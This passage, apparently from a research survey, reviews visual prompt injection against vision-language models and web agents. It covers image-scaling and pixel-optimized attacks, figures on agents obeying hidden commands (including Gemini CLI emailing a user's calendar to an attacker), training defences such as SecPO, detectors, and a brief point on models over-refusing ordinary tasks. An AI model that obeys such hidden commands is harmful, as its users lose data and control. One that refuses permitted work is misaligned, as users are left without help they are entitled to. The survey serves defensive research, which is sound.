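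Researchers first used image scaling to fool classifiers, and *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) analysed why it worked. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used the technique to hide written commands in images. The researchers sent each system images with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, and identified its scaling method from the distortions. For bicubic scaling, they chose a picture with large dark areas and brightened the pixels that had the most weight in the scaling calculation. When the picture was shrunk, those areas turned red, and black letters became visible against them.

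In their main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The model followed the hidden text and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. It could do this without asking because the researchers had connected it to the service Zapier using a default configuration that approved every tool call automatically. They also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark, among others, but gave no success rates.

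Zeeshan and Satti (2025) reported in *Chameleon* (unrelated to the shop attack of the same name) that an adaptive version of the scaling attack succeeded 84.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fixed versions averaged 32.1%.

The attack works best when the user and the model see different versions of a file, as they do with an uploaded picture. On a shop page, the shopper and the agent both see the thumbnail the browser has drawn. Shrinking the screenshot afterwards also gives the attacker limited room. At the sizes in Anthropic's sample code, even nearest-neighbour scaling would keep about 77% of the pixels. Shrinking a 3,840-pixel-wide screen to 1,568 pixels, the limit for older Claude models, would give the attacker more room because it would keep only about one pixel in six, but the attacker would still need to know exactly where the thumbnail falls on the sampling grid.

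In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a version that does not depend on discarded pixels. They used an image generator to blend the shapes of letters into busy textures such as woven cloth, leaves or reptile scales. The texture dominates at full size, but shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the broad light and dark shapes. The researchers tested each generated image on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, and trained the generator further on the images that the model could read at 64 by 64 pixels but not at 512 by 512.

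They then showed 300 images to four closed models and asked what text the models could see. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden instruction from the small version but not from the large one. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The test did not measure whether people would notice the letters. They also asked the models directly about text, which an agent's user is unlikely to do.

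When the researchers put the pictures on web pages, agents noticed the hidden instruction more often but rarely acted on it. An agent using Gemini-3-Flash reported the instruction in 67.67% of runs, up from 37.33% in the baseline, and took a harmful action in 4.00%, up from 2.33%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. If each figure covers 300 runs, that is five or six more runs with harmful actions per model.

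### Predicting which text a model will read

Two 2026 studies from Cisco examined what makes attack text in an image effective. For the first, *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered each of 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection as black text on white and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. They tested twelve type sizes and, at 20 pixels, also compared the unaltered image with nine altered versions, including rotated, blurred and noisy ones. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o, acting as judge, found anything in the reply that would be useful to someone with harmful intent.

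The researchers also measured how closely each image matched its own text. An embedding model converts both into vectors of length 1, and the distance *d* between them depends on the angle:

*d*² = 2 − 2 cos(image, text)

A smaller distance means the embedding model represents the picture and the words as more alike. The table gives the distances from one model, JinaCLIP, and the success rates for some type sizes.

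| Type size | Distance | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 1.265 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 1.242 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 1.192 | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 1.115 | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 1.090 | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Typed text | – | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

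Across the twelve sizes, the correlation (*r*) between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the target model and on which of two embedding models computed the distances. A value of −1 would mean that success rose in a perfectly straight line as distance fell. Across the ten image conditions, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.99.

These correlations compare average results for a few conditions, so they don't show that distance predicts whether a particular prompt will work. The correlations across type sizes also depend heavily on the smallest text. Recalculating the JinaCLIP correlations from the published averages without the 6- and 8-pixel sizes gives −0.57 for Qwen3-VL, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. Distance therefore seems to indicate whether text is legible at all, but is of little help in predicting which of two legible versions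 will work better.

Compliance can also differ widely at similar distances. Moderately blurred text had a distance of 1.162, and Mistral complied with 73.5% of the requests. Text rotated by 30 degrees was slightly closer to its source, at 1.150, but Mistral complied with only 37.7%.

### Using gradients to make words legible

In the second Cisco study, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tested whether reducing the distance makes an attack more effective. They started with text that was tiny, rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded, and searched for a small pixel change δ that would bring the picture closer to its text:

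maximize over δ: average of cos( image vector of (*I* + δ), text vector ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 32/255

The average covers four open embedding models. The search doesn't use the target model and took about two and a half hours per image. In this attack the words are already on the image, and the gradients only help the model recognize them.

The researchers selected 50 requests that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as degraded images, so the starting success rate for those two models was 0%.

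| Degradation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 90 degrees | 0% → 16% | 0% → 22% | 78% → 72% | 40% → 54% |
| 6-pixel type | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 44% → 58% | 54% → 64% |
| 8-pixel type | 0% → 10% | 0% → 8% | 88% → 82% | 68% → 64% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0% → 8% | 0% → 14% | 86% → 74% | 76% → 64% |
| Heavy blur | 0% → 10% | 0% → 28% | 52% → 72% | 44% → 54% |

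With 50 requests, each request accounts for two percentage points. Some of the gain on GPT-4o and Claude could come from the selection alone, because a model that refused once may comply when asked again. The study reports no comparison with random noise of the same strength, which would separate the effect of selection from that of optimization. Success on Mistral and Qwen3-VL fell in five of the ten comparisons.

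Balakrishnan and Mendapara distinguish attacks that fail because the model cannot read the text from those that fail because it refuses the request. In the 6-pixel test, before the pixel optimization, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 images and refused 10 requests. Afterward, it failed to read only 10 images, but refused 28 requests and complied with one. The optimization made the text much more legible but generally did not get the requests past GPT-4o's safety training.

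The researchers also argue that the perturbation can weaken refusals directly. When the text was rotated, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and its successes rose from 0 to 11. Its empty replies also fell, from 13 to 8, so the model was probably reading more of the text. A drop of eight refusals among 50 chosen requests is weak evidence for a separate effect on refusals.

The second barrier is different when the target is an agent. Safety training wouldn't catch a printed command to open the seller's product page, because the request isn't harmful, so the agent has to recognize that the command didn't come from the user. The Cisco results show that gradients can help make text legible, but they don't measure whether an agent would follow it.

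### Hiding a sentence inside a photo

CoTTA, one of the gradient attacks in the Repeat-After-Me comparison, combines faint text with pixel optimization. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, first lay a faint copy of the attacker's sentence over the centre of a photo. They then adjust the remaining pixels until several open CLIP encoders give the photo vectors close to those for the sentence and for a picture of the sentence. Together, the text and the other changes shift each colour value by at most 16 out of 255.

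On 100 photos, with target sentences such as "Search ICML website", the attack succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. A judge compared each reply with the target sentence, and a similarity above 0.3 counted as success, a looser threshold than the 0.5 used in the feature-matching tests. GPT-4o's replies averaged 0.339 in similarity, so the successful ones averaged at most about 0.46.

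In a second test, the photos came with science questions, and the attack aimed to make the model answer "None of the above". It succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time, and the average similarity to the target was 0.820, so nearly every success must have matched the target almost exactly. But that answer is short, and a model might give it to a multiple-choice question even without an attack.

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time and tested it on GPT-4o. Success with the target sentences fell from 74% to 54% without the faint text, to 22% when the search no longer matched the photo to a picture of the sentence, and only to 70% when it no longer matched the photo to the sentence's text vector. The faint text had little influence by itself unless the user asked about text in the image.

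Pictures and text get different vectors even when their content is the same. In the first Cisco study, a clean image of 28-pixel type had an average distance of 1.090 from its own text, or a cosine of about 0.41. An attacker may therefore do better by making the photo's vector resemble those of other pictures of the words. The second Cisco study used only the text vectors as its target, which may partly explain its modest gains on GPT-4o and Claude.

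Using pixels to make words legible to a model may be easier than using them to force an output directly, because capable vision-language models can already read. The pixels only have to make an unfamiliar encoder recognize the words, which then specify the command.

Existing data support the first half of this argument better than the second. CoTTA often got its sentence, or something close to it, into the replies of three commercial models. But in the Repeat-After-Me comparison, it rarely produced an exact tool call, and TransferEns, which optimized directly for one, never did.

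Wording may explain part of CoTTA's difficulty with tool calls. Repeat-After-Me searches for lines the model will follow, while CoTTA's search mainly changes how well the model can perceive a sentence the attacker has already chosen. None of these studies searched for a line the model would follow and then used gradients to hide it in a photo.

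## Whether training against readable commands also protects against crafted pixels

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in the content it reads. In 2026 tests, this training worked well against both typed commands and commands printed in pictures. A limited search found no study that used optimized pixels to attack a model trained this way. The evidence on whether the training protects against crafted images is therefore indirect, and most of it suggests that any protection would be patchy.

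### What the training teaches

A well-documented open recipe is Meta-SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It starts from a collection of ordinary requests that come with data, such as a question about a passage, and turns each one into a simulated attack:

1. Take a request and its data.
2. Pick another request at random and insert it at the beginning or end of the data, as an attacker would.
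3. Give the undefended model the original request with clean data, and keep its reply as the good answer.
4. Give the undefended model the inserted request on its own, and keep that reply as the bad answer.

The model then learns to prefer the good answer even when the data contains the inserted request. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. In one training example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the inserted request asks for an anagram of "fire". The good answer is the program, and the bad answer is "rife".

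The software also puts the user's request and the untrusted data in separate messages with different labels. Training teaches the model to follow instructions in the message labelled as the user's and to treat the other message as data.

Meta-SecAlign does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a general method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. Let *x* be the input that contains the inserted request, *P* the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *P*₀ the probability that the undefended model gives to it. The loss is

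−log σ( β log [*P*(good | *x*) / *P*₀(good | *x*)] − β log [*P*(bad | *x*) / *P*₀(bad | *x*)] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. It measures both changes relative to the undefended model, which keeps the new model from drifting so far that it can no longer do ordinary work.

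Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, argue that this starting point is the recipe's main flaw. Given an input with an inserted request, the undefended model tends to obey it, so the loss ties the new model to the very behaviour that the training should remove. They make one change. Where DPO uses the undefended model's probabilities on the contaminated input *x*, SecPO uses its probabilities on the clean input *c*:

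−log σ( β log [*P*(good | *x*) / *P*₀(good | *c*)] − β log [*P*(bad | *x*) / *P*₀(bad | *c*)] )

The target is now a model that replies to the contaminated input as the undefended model would have replied without the attack.

The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Each number is the logarithm of an answer's probability, so a number closer to zero means a more likely answer.

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
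|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, contaminated input | −120 | −20 |
| Undefended model, clean input | −20 | −200 |
| Model partway through training, contaminated input | −60 | −60 |

With β = 0.1, the value that Chen, Peng and colleagues used, the expression inside σ is

- DPO: 0.1 × [(−60 + 120) − (−60 + 20)] = 10
- SecPO: 0.1 × [(−60 + 20) − (−60 + 200)] = −18

The higher this value, the less the model learns from the example. At 10, DPO gives the example a weight of about 0.00005 in the next update, even though the model is still no more likely to give the good answer than the bad one. At −18, SecPO gives the example a weight of almost 1. Both losses push the model in the same direction on any single example, but SecPO gives the most weight to examples where the inserted request had most changed the undefended model's behaviour.

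In a training run on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

### Training on searched attacks

Meta-SecAlign inserts its attacks with a fixed template, and a model that has seen only weak attacks may fail against strong ones. Adversarial training instead looks for the worst attack at each step and trains on that:

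minimize over the weights: average over examples of ( max over attacks *a* in *A* of *L*(weights, *a*) )

*A* is the set of attacks the developer considers. In adversarial training of image classifiers, *A* consists of small pixel changes, and gradients find damaging ones quickly. In SecPO, *A* contains only text. For each example, one of Google's Gemini models proposes eight wordings of the attack, the current version of the model being trained replies to each, and another Gemini model scores the replies. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model being trained then learns from the best wording.

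This took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors for Llama-3.1-8B. Chen, Peng and colleagues saved the attacks and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model that also accepts images. They then attacked both models with three methods not used in training. The Genetic attack evolves a population of wordings, TAP explores a branching tree of them, and PISmith trains a separate model to write them. The table shows success rates against Qwen3.6-27B on 1,024 test cases.

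| Attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Meta-SecAlign had looked nearly safe against simple fixed attacks, which succeeded 2.9% of the time. Its results here show that a low success rate for weak attacks can be poor evidence of safety. This is a reason for caution about any claim that the stronger model would also resist crafted images, a kind of attack it has not faced.

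The protection did extend beyond the training examples in other ways. None of those examples involved an agent taking actions. Yet on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email, the Genetic attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model. The same team measured a rate of 11.3% for the much larger GPT-5.5. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

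### From typed text to printed words

The closest evidence on images comes from the same study. Chen, Peng and colleagues attacked the three versions of Qwen3.6-27B with Repeat-After-Me, which searches for an effective line of text and prints it on a picture. The attacker had up to 1,600 attempts per case.

| | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: reveal private data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
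| Attack: call a tool | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Attack: call a tool in OpenClaw | 80% | 92% | 0% |
| No attack: document questions answered correctly | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The training data contained no images, so the model's distrust of typed commands must have carried over to commands printed in images. Meta-SecAlign's training, which used weaker attacks, barely carried over, and in OpenClaw attacks succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign than against the undefended model.

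This is surprising because Zhang, Baroian and colleagues had earlier found that training models to follow typed instructions did little to make them follow instructions in pictures. Learning to distrust instructions seems to have transferred from text to pictures more easily than learning to follow them. One possible reason is that the model learned to discount commands in anything labeled as untrusted data, whatever form they take. This is a guess, because the study did not vary the label and the form separately.

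The zeros deserve some caution. If this test used 100 tasks per goal, as the original Repeat-After-Me tests did, no successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner co-authored Meta-SecAlign, Repeat-After-Me and SecPO, so the same people helped design the attack, the defence and the rival defence that it beat. An outside team might find attack wordings that they did not.

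The pictures were scanned documents, whose untrusted content is easy to label. Chen, Peng and colleagues assume the agent is told which parts of its input to trust. Telling it this is harder with a screenshot, because everything on the screen arrives under one label. An agent could treat the whole screenshot as untrusted, but it would still have to act on some of what it reads there.

### Gradient attacks on the trained model

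An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to choose the wording of an attack instead of searching by trial and error. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B against GCG, a white-box method that chooses the tokens of a string in the attacker's text this way. GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time against the model trained with SecPO on searched attacks, and 8.7% of the time against the version trained with the DPO loss on the same kind of attacks. Another white-box attack, which exploits the markers that separate messages, succeeded slightly more often against the SecPO version (10.6%) than the DPO version (9.7%).

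These rates are low for an attacker who can inspect everything, but they are weak evidence about pixel attacks. An attacker can shift a pixel value slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but has to swap a token for a different one, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of the swap. Chen, Peng and colleagues note that finding attack tokens is much harder than finding adversarial images, so GCG may have failed partly because text is hard to search. GCG is also a general method. In 2025, Nishit Pandya and colleagues published a white-box attack designed to break this kind of training, and a defence that resists GCG might not resist theirs.

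A text-only experiment in the SecPO paper comes closer to testing crafted images. A picture reaches the language model as vectors, which can take values that no word would produce. Chen, Peng and colleagues tried adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B with a similar kind of attack. They added ten unconstrained vectors to each training example, adjusted them by gradient descent for five or ten steps to make the bad answer more likely, and trained the model on the result with the DPO loss.

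Simple text attacks succeeded more often against these models than after ordinary Meta-SecAlign training. The success rate was between 2.2% and 7.0%, depending on where the vectors went and how many steps the attacker took, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training. In the worst case, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, fell from 46.7% to 25.9%.

The researchers dropped the idea because they cared about text attacks, which was reasonable for that purpose. But they did not report how well these models resist attacks that use free vectors, which matters more for crafted images. Six configurations on one small model are also too few to rule the approach out.

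### When there is no instruction to distrust

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether training against readable commands also protects against crafted pixels, so what follows is inferred from how the attacks work. The answer depends largely on what a crafted image does inside the model.

Some crafted images act like hidden instructions. CoTTA, for example, makes a photo's vectors resemble those of a written sentence. Repeat-After-Me also mentions earlier attacks that use images to imitate the effect of a text prompt on a model whose weights the attacker has. If the language model treats such an image as a command from untrusted content, the distrust it learned from text could apply. The 0% results on printed commands make this more plausible, at least for images that convey readable words to the model.

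Training a model to ignore commands doesn't directly address images that change what the agent sees, because those images contain no command. For example, the seller's photo might make the model see a stand that the television doesn't have.

Text-only training is unlikely to protect against crafted pixels, partly because it doesn't change the vision encoder. The training examples contained no images, so a photo whose pixels mislead the encoder would produce the same misleading vectors after training as before.

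The trained model also has to keep using untrusted data. In one task without an attack, a user asked the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy another pair if it was below 4.0. The SecPO model found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair, which Chen, Peng and colleagues rightly count as a success. But if a crafted image had made the model read 4.2 instead of 3.2, the same reasoning would have led it to wrongly skip the purchase.

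Chen, Peng and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still worked against the SecPO model and found that they often presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 attacks from the DTaP benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task. The researchers expect future attackers to give no instructions and instead supply false information, such as a fake bug report that leads the agent to download a harmful package. A photo that misrepresents a product would be a visual version of this attack.

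Finally, an attacker with white-box access can force the model to write a chosen string, as Aichberger and colleagues did. The attacker runs gradient descent through the trained model, so the search accounts for whatever the training changed. Distrust may make the chosen string much less likely at the start, which could make the search longer or require larger pixel changes, but it is unknown whether the search would fail. The training lowers the probability of bad answers on the text attacks in *A* and gives no guarantee about pixel changes outside *A*.

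An attacker might also build the image on the original open model and send it to an agent running the defended version. The image could then fail just because the weights have changed. In Seip and Hein's tests, further training clearly weakened the images on only one of four adapted models, so further training alone is an unreliable defence. But it can break some images, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of teaching the model to distrust on-screen commands.

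### Evidence from smaller models

Older research on CLIP gives a rough idea of how well robustness to attacks on one kind of input carries over to another. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of training CLIP to classify pictures. Their image attack altered pixels, and their text attack replaced words in the list of category names that CLIP compares with the picture. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that CLIP classified correctly.

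| Training | Altered pixels | Altered category names | Both | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% | 59.16% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.88% | 17.61% | 3.47% | 64.57% |
| Adversarial images only | 41.47% | 15.84% | 11.96% | 63.29% |
| Adversarial images and text | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% | 67.79% |

Training CLIP on adversarial images greatly improved its accuracy under pixel attack but barely helped against altered names. Ordinary fine-tuning, without any attacks, did slightly better against altered names. CLIP became robust to both attacks only when it trained on both.

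This is only weak evidence that robustness doesn't spread from one kind of input to another. The comparison has no version trained on adversarial text alone, so it doesn't test the direction that matters for SecPO. Changing a category name is also different from giving a command, and CLIP doesn't follow instructions, so it could not have learned to distrust them.

Model size also appears to affect the two attacks differently. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside handwritten notes with an unrelated word and asked models to choose between the object and the word. Three versions of the open model LLaVA, all with the same vision encoder, answered correctly 58.4% (7 billion parameters), 58.0% (13 billion) and 84.9% (34 billion) of the time. A larger language model can apparently correct for an encoder that gives too much weight to written words.

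Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, found that a larger language model didn't help against pixel attacks. They changed each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 and scored how well the models' captions matched those written by people. Under the strongest attack, the score fell from 119.0 to 12.5 for a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and from 123.7 to 7.0 for one with 13 billion. They suggest that a larger language model can't do much with image vectors that are already wrong.

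The two studies don't establish that language models can resist words but not pixels. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters didn't help against crafted pixels or handwritten words. Resistance to handwritten words improved at 34 billion, a size that Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test.

### Robust encoders and written words

In the other direction, training against crafted pixels may not protect against readable commands. Several groups have adversarially trained CLIP's vision encoder. One of the main methods, FARE, trains the encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. That should make small pixel changes less harmful. But the original encoder already reads words and gives them a lot of weight, and the new encoder is trained to imitate it.

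In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues tested six adversarially trained CLIP encoders, four of them made with FARE. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached, these encoders classified 31.6% of the photos correctly, fewer than ordinary CLIP encoders did. They also did worse on a set of unaltered photos that are hard for image classifiers.

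Ordinary training choices seem to matter more for this weakness. SigLIP2, a family of encoders without adversarial training, did better than the robust CLIP encoders in nearly all the tests. In the *SCAM* tests, one CLIP design's accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on which set of captioned pictures it was trained on.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the cause inside CLIP and found attention heads (small units that move information between patches) that respond mostly to written words. Weakening those heads made CLIP better at recognizing objects with misleading labels, with no retraining, and also helped vision-language models answer questions about such pictures. This is another reason to treat the two weaknesses separately, since weakening the parts that read words wouldn't obviously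 stop pixel changes from misleading the rest of the encoder.

Such a fix would be risky for an agent that shops, because it needs to read prices in pictures. A robust encoder might cause a similar problem. Small type on a screen consists of fine differences between neighbouring pixels, so an encoder that has learned to ignore small pixel changes may read it less well. This is an inference, but it would be easy to test.

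It is also unclear how much a robust encoder would help an agent against pixel attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite earlier work on FARE as evidence that strengthening the encoder is enough to protect a vision-language model. Their own tests used ordinary encoders, and the results show why adding a robust encoder next to an ordinary one might not work. When the attacker altered the picture sent to one of a model's two encoders and left the other's clean, the caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0. A limited search found no study that replaced a computer-use agent's encoder with an adversarially trained one and then tested the agent against both crafted images and readable injections.

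Recent work on defending web agents has mostly left out pixel attacks. *WARD* (2026) describes an adversarially trained model that guards an agent, but covers only attacks whose intent appears in text or in visible content that a person could interpret. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) excludes pixel-level changes from its tests.

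### The deciding experiment

A fair test would be to train one vision-language model only on text attacks and attack it with crafted images before and after that training. Most of the materials exist. Chen, Peng and colleagues have released two defended versions of Qwen3.6-27B, one trained with Meta-SecAlign and one with SecPO, along with the undefended model.

The experiment needs those three versions of the model and a fourth given the same amount of extra training on examples without attacks. The fourth version shows how many crafted images fail just because the weights have changed. Training Qwen3.6-27B on the saved attacks took 7 hours on eight graphics processors, so training a control of the same size is practical.

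All four versions should receive the same messages in the same format. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that adding a random sentence or string to the start of the prompt protected a model about as well as warning it that the picture might have been altered. A crafted image can therefore fail because the surrounding text is different. If only the defended model received the screenshot in a message labelled as untrusted, the label might stop the attack, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute the protection to the training.

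**Attacks.** The researchers should build images in three ways:

- on each version of the model, with full access to its weights;
- on the undefended model, for use against the other versions;
- on separate open encoders, for an attacker who doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

Crafting pixels against the defended model is the hardest test of the training. Crafting them against the original model matches a seller who can download that open model but can't get the defended one. The evaluation should also include Repeat-After-Me, to confirm that the defended model still resists readable commands in the same setup.

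Each kind of image should be tested with three separate targets, because the inference above predicts different results for them. The first is an exact tool call that the software can execute. The second is a wrong choice, such as the seller's television instead of the cheapest. The third is an image whose vectors resemble those of a written command, against which learned distrust should be most likely to work. An attack should count as successful only if the action takes place in the test environment.

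A test shows that a defence stops an attack only if the attack works without the defence. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025), an image-only attack called JIP succeeded 0% of the time in every setting tested, so a defended agent would have scored perfectly against it. Each attack should first succeed on the undefended model, and random changes of the same size to the picture should fail.

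The search against the defended model should also run for as many steps as it needs, since a fixed limit could make a slow search look like a failed one. If images built on the undefended model work better against the defended model than images built on the defended model itself, the search has probably gone wrong, because an attacker with the defended weights could always have used the images built on the undefended model.

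Every version should also be tested on the same tasks with no attack, including some where it has to follow a harmless instruction on the page, because a model that refuses often will look secure. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 followed the fewest injected commands on DTaP, at 2.2%, but completed only 70.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, where an agent has to act on what it reads. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and they attribute much of the difference to excessive refusals.

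About 200 tasks per version would be enough to detect a fall in attack success from 90% to 80% roughly four times out of five. Detecting smaller differences would take more tasks.

The pattern of results would show what the training had done.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The SecPO version resists images that resemble a written command but still picks the wrong television | Learned distrust covers commands in any form, but not false information |
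| It resists images built on the undefended model, and so does the version with ordinary extra training | The images failed because the weights changed |
| It resists those images, but the version with ordinary extra training does not | Learned distrust helps against attackers who have only the original model |
| It resists all the images, including those built on its own weights, and still does ordinary tasks well | Text training protects against crafted pixels more broadly than the inference above suggests |
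| It resists the images but often refuses ordinary tasks | The model has become more cautious in general |

The white-box search would take the most compute. Aichberger and colleagues' single-screenshot attacks used up to 3,000 steps per picture. At that rate, making 200 pictures for one goal and one version of the model would take up to 600,000 gradient calculations through a model with 27 billion parameters. Making the pictures work on changing pages, as a real seller would have to, would take several times more.

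## What detectors and image filters catch

A developer can also add defences around an agent without changing its training, which is often the only choice for someone building on a closed model. Each common kind uses different information.

| Defence | What it receives | What it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | The screenshot, often with the page's HTML and the user's request | Content that looks like an attack |
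| Action check | The user's request, the steps so far, the screenshot and the proposed action | An action that doesn't serve the request |
| Image filter | The screenshot's pixels | Nothing, because it changes every image in the same way, which may damage crafted pixels |

### A guard trained on written attacks

WARD, the guard described in *WARD*, reads each page's screenshot and HTML together with the user's request and labels the page malicious or benign. Its developers trained two small models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, in three stages:

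1. A language model wrote malicious messages to suit particular pages, such as a banner or a product description, and harmless messages for the same places. This gave about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms.
2. The developers added text aimed at the guard itself, which tried to change its verdict.
3. An attacker model rewrote its messages, up to five times each, until one got past the guard. The guard then trained on the messages that had worked.

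On VPI-Bench, WARD cut the average success rate of attacks from 33.7% to 0% for a computer-use agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 77.0% to 0% for a browser agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro. In a test on harmless websites, the smaller WARD model raised false alarms on about 20 of 7,605 steps (0.26%). It took about 2.2 seconds per page, less than the agents took to choose an action, so it could run alongside them without slowing them down. When an attacker could revise each message up to ten times, about 3% to 6% of cases got past WARD, depending on the model's size.

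WARD looks only for content that a person could interpret, so its developers warn that it may not stop pixel-level attacks such as WebInject. They consider these attacks less practical because the attacker needs the agent's model or a surrogate, must control how the page is rendered, and must tune the attack for each page. The need for a model applies to most crafted images. The other two requirements fit WebInject better than attacks on product photos, since WebMirage and PRAC change only one picture on someone else's site and work across many page arrangements.

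### What detectors find when there is less to read

*WAInjectBench* compared six text detectors and six image detectors. The table shows how much each group caught when an alarm from any one detector in the group was enough to flag a sample.

| Sample | Text detectors | Image detectors |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench attacks | 71.0% to 98.3% | 95.2% |
| Forum posts and issue reports containing commands | 60.7% | 100% |
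| Pop-ups based on Zhang, Yu and Yang's attack | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| Hidden HTML text with no explicit command | 0% | – |
| Captions from crafted photos, with a command | 40.4% | – |
| Captions from crafted photos, with no command | 8.3% | – |
| Crafted photos on their own | – | 28.9% |
| Screenshots containing a crafted photo | – | 12.0% |
| WebInject screenshots | – | 12.8% |
| Ordinary text or screenshots, flagged by mistake | 1.7% | 16.8% |

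The combined image detectors flagged 12.8% of WebInject screenshots but 16.8% of ordinary ones, so an alarm was not evidence that the pixels had been altered. The best single image detector, a prompt asking GPT-4o to look for injections, caught about three quarters of the pop-ups but none of the WebInject screenshots. Newer models may read pages better than GPT-4o, but WebInject screenshots contain no written command for them to find.

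Attackers can also make written commands harder to detect by rewording them. When the researchers rewrote forum attacks to remove the explicit instructions but keep their purpose, the detection rate of one GPT-4o-based text detector fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. (The main results give 60.7% for the same detector and attack, so the starting point is uncertain.)

False alarms also add up on long pages. The combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of individual comments and issue reports. The pages in that test held about 6.7 of these each, so if the errors were independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one false alarm would be

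1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

### Measuring the picture instead of reading it

A detector can also look for signs of tampering without trying to understand the page. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, do this by measuring how much the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels vary across a screenshot:

φ = average(*g*²) − (average *g*)²

Here *g* is the size of the brightness change at a pixel. SnapGuard raises an alarm when φ is below 4,450, because its developers found that attack pages tended to be unusually smooth. It also extracts the page's text and searches it for phrases that call for action, such as requests for a password. It inverts the near-white parts of the screenshot and reads the page again to recover faint text.

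φ depends much more on how plain a page is than on small pixel changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that *g* is 200 at the edges of letters and pictures and 0 everywhere else. If edges cover 10% of the page, φ is 3,600 and SnapGuard raises an alarm. If they cover 30%, φ is 8,400 and it doesn't. If crafted pixels raise *g* to about 10 in the flat areas of the first page, φ falls only to about 3,250.

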